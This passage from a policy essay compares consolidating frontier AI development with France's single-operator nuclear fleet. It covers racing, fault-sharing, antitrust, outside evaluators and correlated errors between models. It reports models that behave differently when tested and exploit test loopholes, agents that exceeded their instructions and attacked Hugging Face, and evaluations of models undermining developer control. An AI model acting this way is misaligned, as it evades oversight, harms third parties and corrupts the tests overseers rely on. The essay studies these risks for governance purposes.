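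A single American project could ease or intensify the rivalry with China. Pooling computing power might give the United States a bigger lead, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage. But a single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own efforts or trying harder to steal American models. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would also find it harder to order a pause.

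*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when a country races as a precaution, because it expects its rivals to race anyway, it makes them more likely to do so. A national project that looked like a bid for dominance could therefore cause more racing abroad than it prevented at home.

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would have too much power. It would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its wrongdoing, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems to others. It would probably work closely with the government, which could make it easier for a small group to seize control. Legal limits would help, but the people in charge could remove them more easily than they could remove a competitor. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, but stresses that the question is very uncertain.

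Much depends on what the project is for. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that a cautious public developer could improve safety even if private firms kept competing with it. EDF was also a public company, but the government wanted it to build quickly.

### What the French record adds

France hurried to build reactors without a domestic race. After the oil crisis, the government set a fast schedule through the Messmer plan. A single AI project could be just as hasty if its government feared falling behind China.

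Because EDF had no rival, its engineers could save a design improvement for the next series without losing customers to a competitor that used it first. A sole AI developer could similarly hold back a new model for more testing. But EDF became less disciplined when equipment makers and the atomic energy commission pressed for new designs, so pressure from within a national programme can partly replace pressure from competitors.

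EDF could also slow down without losing business to a competitor. When the government cut reactor orders in the 1980s, no other French company could take them over. This is the best French evidence that a single developer would find restraint easier. But it is limited, because France slowed down after ordering too many reactors, not because it thought they were unsafe.

The slowdown also came late. Official forecasts of electricity demand were far too high, and France had no second operator with its own forecast to act on. American utilities also ordered too many reactors, but each could cancel when its own forecast changed. A single AI project that misjudged how soon its safety methods would be ready would have no competitor working from a different estimate. Having several developers guards against such a mistake only if each judges for itself, but in Choi and colleagues' model a firm sometimes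 releases early just because its rival does.

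## Would fewer frontier AI developers learn more about safety?

One reason to want fewer frontier AI developers is to slow a race between them. Another is that a few large developers might learn more from their mistakes than many small ones. The nuclear industry's structure affected learning because builders repeated designs, operators passed on news of faults, plants had defects in common, and regulators grew close to the companies they oversaw. Each of these works differently when the product is software.

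### What corresponds to what

A frontier AI developer designs a model, trains it, runs it for customers and is responsible for its safety. The nuclear industry divides similar jobs among different companies. Every developer is therefore more integrated than EDF, which bought its reactors from Framatome.

| Nuclear power | Frontier AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Developer | Well, but the developer also does the work of the vendor and architect-engineer |
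| Reactor series | Model generation | Partly: a series runs for decades, a model for months |
| One reactor in a series | One running copy of a model | Poorly: copies are identical and cost almost nothing to make |
| Retrofit | Model update | Well for models the developer hosts, not at all for models it has released for download |
| Generic defect | Fault in a model | Well: every copy has it |
| Near miss | AI agent exceeds its instructions without serious harm | Partly: there is no agreed definition |
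| Experience feedback through INPO | Industry forum and outside evaluators | Partly: both are new and voluntary |
| Nothing | Theft or release of a complete working model | No match |
| Nothing | Model that behaves differently during tests | No match |
| Nothing | Model that helps to build its successor | No match |

Some differences between reactors and AI models matter a great deal for safety. OpenAI warns that attackers could retrain an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to ignore its safety training. After releasing such a model, the company could not add safeguards or withdraw it. Testing a model is also less reliable than inspecting a reactor, where a cracked nozzle looks the same whether or not the plant expects an inspection. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from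 real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI and sorts them into four groups. The first three cover the early development of a powerful technology, international security, and international institutions. The fourth and newest covers domestic safety regulation, and is fairly optimistic that AI regulators can adapt methods from nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

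Critics of these comparisons argue that AI is harder to monitor than uranium because it is software, and that it changes much faster than nuclear technology. They add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, and that the world has not agreed on the dangers of AI as it did on those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

The objection about private companies is weak, because American utilities were mostly private too. Difficulty of monitoring is a bigger problem for a treaty between rival states than for a regulator who can enter a company's offices. The objection about speed is much stronger, since EDF's method depended on keeping designs fixed for years. The lack of agreement also matters, because American utilities accepted INPO's inspections after an accident that affected them all, and AI developers have had no comparable shock.

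Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it is useful to know that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) think civil nuclear power is a fairer comparison than weapons, since the danger with both AI and nuclear power is an accident with a useful technology. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, warns against expecting blueprints. She points out that governments adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to agree on, not the most reliable ones.

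Some of the works Hatz reviewed also raise the problem of drawing conclusions from a single case. This problem applies strongly to the French fleet, the only large one here that had one operator and one vendor throughout.

### What repeats when the models change

EDF's builders improved by building the same reactor design repeatedly, but an AI developer only has to train a model once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow. The saving from repetition, about 8 per cent for a second identical reactor, therefore has no real counterpart in AI, and a small developer can copy its model as easily as a large one can.

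Copies of a model do accumulate operating experience, as identical reactors do. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with frontier models, and a fault appears once in every billion conversations. If everyone used one model, the fault would appear about every 10 days. If five developers shared the users equally, each would see a fault this rare in its own model about every 50 days. Both intervals are short compared with the months a model stays in use. In the nuclear cases, the main delay usually came after the first signs of a fault, when people failed to recognise the signs or act on them.

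Lessons from one model may not apply to the next. EDF's 28 CPY reactors have shared a design for four decades, while developers replace frontier models within months. The pace is also increasing. In November, AP (2026) reported an outside analysis that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

A safety test can be reused on successive models. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*, Anthropic has used a testing kit called Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. One AI model puts the model under test through scripted scenarios, and another scores the transcripts for deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. In May 2026, Anthropic gave the kit to Meridian Labs, a new non-profit that runs tests independently of developers. Experience with a test can therefore build up outside any one company, without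 developers having to merge.

Tests also have to change. OpenAI points out that an AI agent's performance depends on the software around it, which controls how the agent uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Two generations of a model may get different scores because this software changed, so their results are harder to compare than those from inspections of two identical reactors.

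Having fewer developers would therefore help this kind of learning only if it also slowed the release of new models.

### Passing on a fault

A company can roll out a repair to an AI model much faster than a repair to its reactors. EDF took more than a decade to bring its new emergency procedures to its whole fleet. A developer that hosts its own models can change or withdraw one for all its customers at once. Fast rollout is a clear advantage of having few operators, but each developer already has it for its own products.

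Warnings can still get lost inside a company, as Dunn's did at Babcock & Wilcox. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that from late August new cases of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two, several of them involving OpenAI again. The OpenAI cases suggest how much a single company has to check, but they do not prove that it failed to learn from the first attack, because some may have begun before it could act.

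The main channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the Forum supports independent safety research, helps members coordinate on principles and policy, and announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It has published very little about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell which faults members report or whether anyone checks that the other members have acted, a check nobody made for the stuck valves at Babcock & Wilcox plants in 1978.

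Voluntary bodies can achieve more than this. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied industry safety initiatives in aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can reduce the risks of frontier AI by drawing on the companies' own expertise, and they make recommendations for industry groups such as the Forum and for national regulators. INPO's history supports their conclusion, though INPO needed the backing of a public regulator.

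In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. One limitation, Felstead notes, is that they tested only models already released to the public. Such tests can find faults that customers are already exposed to, but they can't prevent the release of a dangerous model.

American antitrust law makes closer cooperation risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn some of these outright, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. They judge most others by weighing their benefits and harms to competition. A simple warning about a fault should normally get this milder treatment, but it might contain commercially sensitive details. Felstead thinks even an unfounded fear of legal action may deter companies from cooperating. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what they would allow.

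The legal risk grows if a warning obliges other companies to act. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on the model, and other developers should be told of the failure and pause similar work. Felstead assesses four versions of this plan.

| How developers would pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
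| Each decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract with one another | High, because courts may see an agreement to limit output |
| Each promises a shared auditor to pause when told | Uncertain, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

A merger would let the merging companies share everything, but it would have to comply with antitrust law. A legal duty to report faults and act on them could bring much of the same benefit without a merger. Such a duty would need a clear definition of a fault. Ortega, one of the three researchers who studied aviation and nuclear power, recommends in a separate work that developers decide in advance which events they must report.

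### Evaluators inside several companies

Outside evaluators can also spot faults that developers have in common, because one team can examine several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

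Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety evidence, because some of it could help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups of evaluators.

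| | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Who takes part | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk teams | What each agreed assessment needs |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
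| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can remove certain kinds of information | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

The assessments at OpenAI are narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Under a further restriction quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

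Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports this objection and OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Von Arx's concern fits the nuclear record. At Davis-Besse, one sign of the leak was how often staff had to clean the air coolers, and an evaluator with a narrow assignment could easily miss such a sign.

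METR works at both companies, so it may notice that they share a problem. But rivalry limits what it can pass on, whereas the utilities in INPO had far less to hide from one another. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers.

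METR's access was still useful. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### Do different developers' models make different mistakes?

Reactors in the same series are never quite identical, and the corrosion found in 2021 did not affect every reactor in the exposed series. Copies of an AI model differ only in their instructions, their tools and the randomness in each answer, so they all share any fault in the model itself. A country that relied on one model would be even more exposed to correlated failure than France was.

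Having several developers protects against this only if their models fail in different ways, and they often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Two related Meta models did so 97 per cent of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87 per cent of the time, although neither company had announced a link between them. These two models both failed on about 22 per cent of all the questions. More accurate models tended to share more errors.

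Separate suppliers did not protect EDF either, since two different forges had made steel with the same fault.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts instead. It gave 568 questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of Anthropic's Claude models and one of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data hardly changed this. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

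A standard formula shows what such correlations mean for diversity. If n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and each pair has correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

independent equivalent = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For the three models, this is:

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

| Number of developers | Independent equivalent at r = 0.2 | Independent equivalent at r = 0.77 |
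|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.26 |

Going from five developers to three would barely reduce diversity at the correlation measured for AI models, but would reduce it by about a quarter at the human level of correlation.

The difference between models and people may be smaller than it looks, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from other research that used different questions. The models are also old. Still, if more accurate models share more errors, better models will not necessarily be more diverse.

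Shared errors are hard to detect because models can make them with high confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got the same six questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, their average confidence scores were about 0.85 and 0.78, respectively. The sample was small, and some of the overlap could be chance, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two companies' models as proof that an answer is right. Kits like Petri could have the same problem, because a model that judges another may share its blind spots.

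Counting shared wrong answers can also mislead, because one wrong option may tempt almost any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter measure. Among all cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it counts how often both give the same wrong answer. It then compares this with what one would expect from the two models' error rates and the habits of other models. For example, if two models are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of each other, the chance that both are wrong when at least one is would be:

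(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.11

If two models that are both wrong normally pick the same answer half the time, the expected figure is about 5.6 per cent. A much higher figure would mean that the pair shared an unusual weakness. Regulators could use this kind of test to check whether a second developer adds protection.

All these studies measure wrong answers, not dangerous behaviour. Whether an agent deceives people or exceeds its instructions may depend more on training methods and safeguards than on what the model knows, and these could vary more between companies than their models' knowledge does. A security failure at one company also does not necessarily affect another. Having several developers therefore still provides some protection, but probably much less than one would expect from their number.

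### Overseeing one dominant developer

One developer could come to dominate frontier AI. Felstead notes that RAND, an American research institute, thinks the market for the general-purpose models behind AI products has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several can. If one developer did dominate, a regulator would have fewer companies to inspect, but evaluators would depend on that company for access.

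Competition has so far helped outside evaluators gain access to AI developers. Anthropic was the first to promise them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then made the same promise. When OpenAI's terms turned out to be narrower, critics could compare them with Anthropic's, a comparison that a sole developer would not face. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's programme because nobody had forced the company to start it, but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise.

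An evaluator with access to a company may still not be independent of it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. Some of METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access.

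Money is less of a problem in METR's case. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. But METR still needs the companies' permission to do its work. If one developer shut it out today, it could continue at others, but if there were only one developer, a critical report could end its work.

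Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to developers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic is working with the consulting company Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators may see and no settled way to fund them. A dominant developer could largely decide both access and funding to suit itself.

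Overseers can also become too accommodating when there are several companies. Japan had several nuclear operators before the 2011 Fukushima accident. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found Japan's nuclear oversight system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts.

If most businesses relied on one developer's models, a regulator who found a dangerous fault might hesitate to withdraw them, just as France could not easily spare its cracked reactors. With several developers, customers could switch, though another developer's models might have the same fault.

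A regulator's legal powers may matter more than the number of companies. France's safety authority could halt work at Flamanville in 2008 even though EDF was the country's only operator. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 AI companies published or updated plans for managing serious risks in 2025, but that most such efforts were still voluntary. Several of the works Hatz reviewed recommend a single public regulator with a clear mandate, its own technical experts and oversight of AI from development onwards. The evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish warnings but cannot order either company to act on them.
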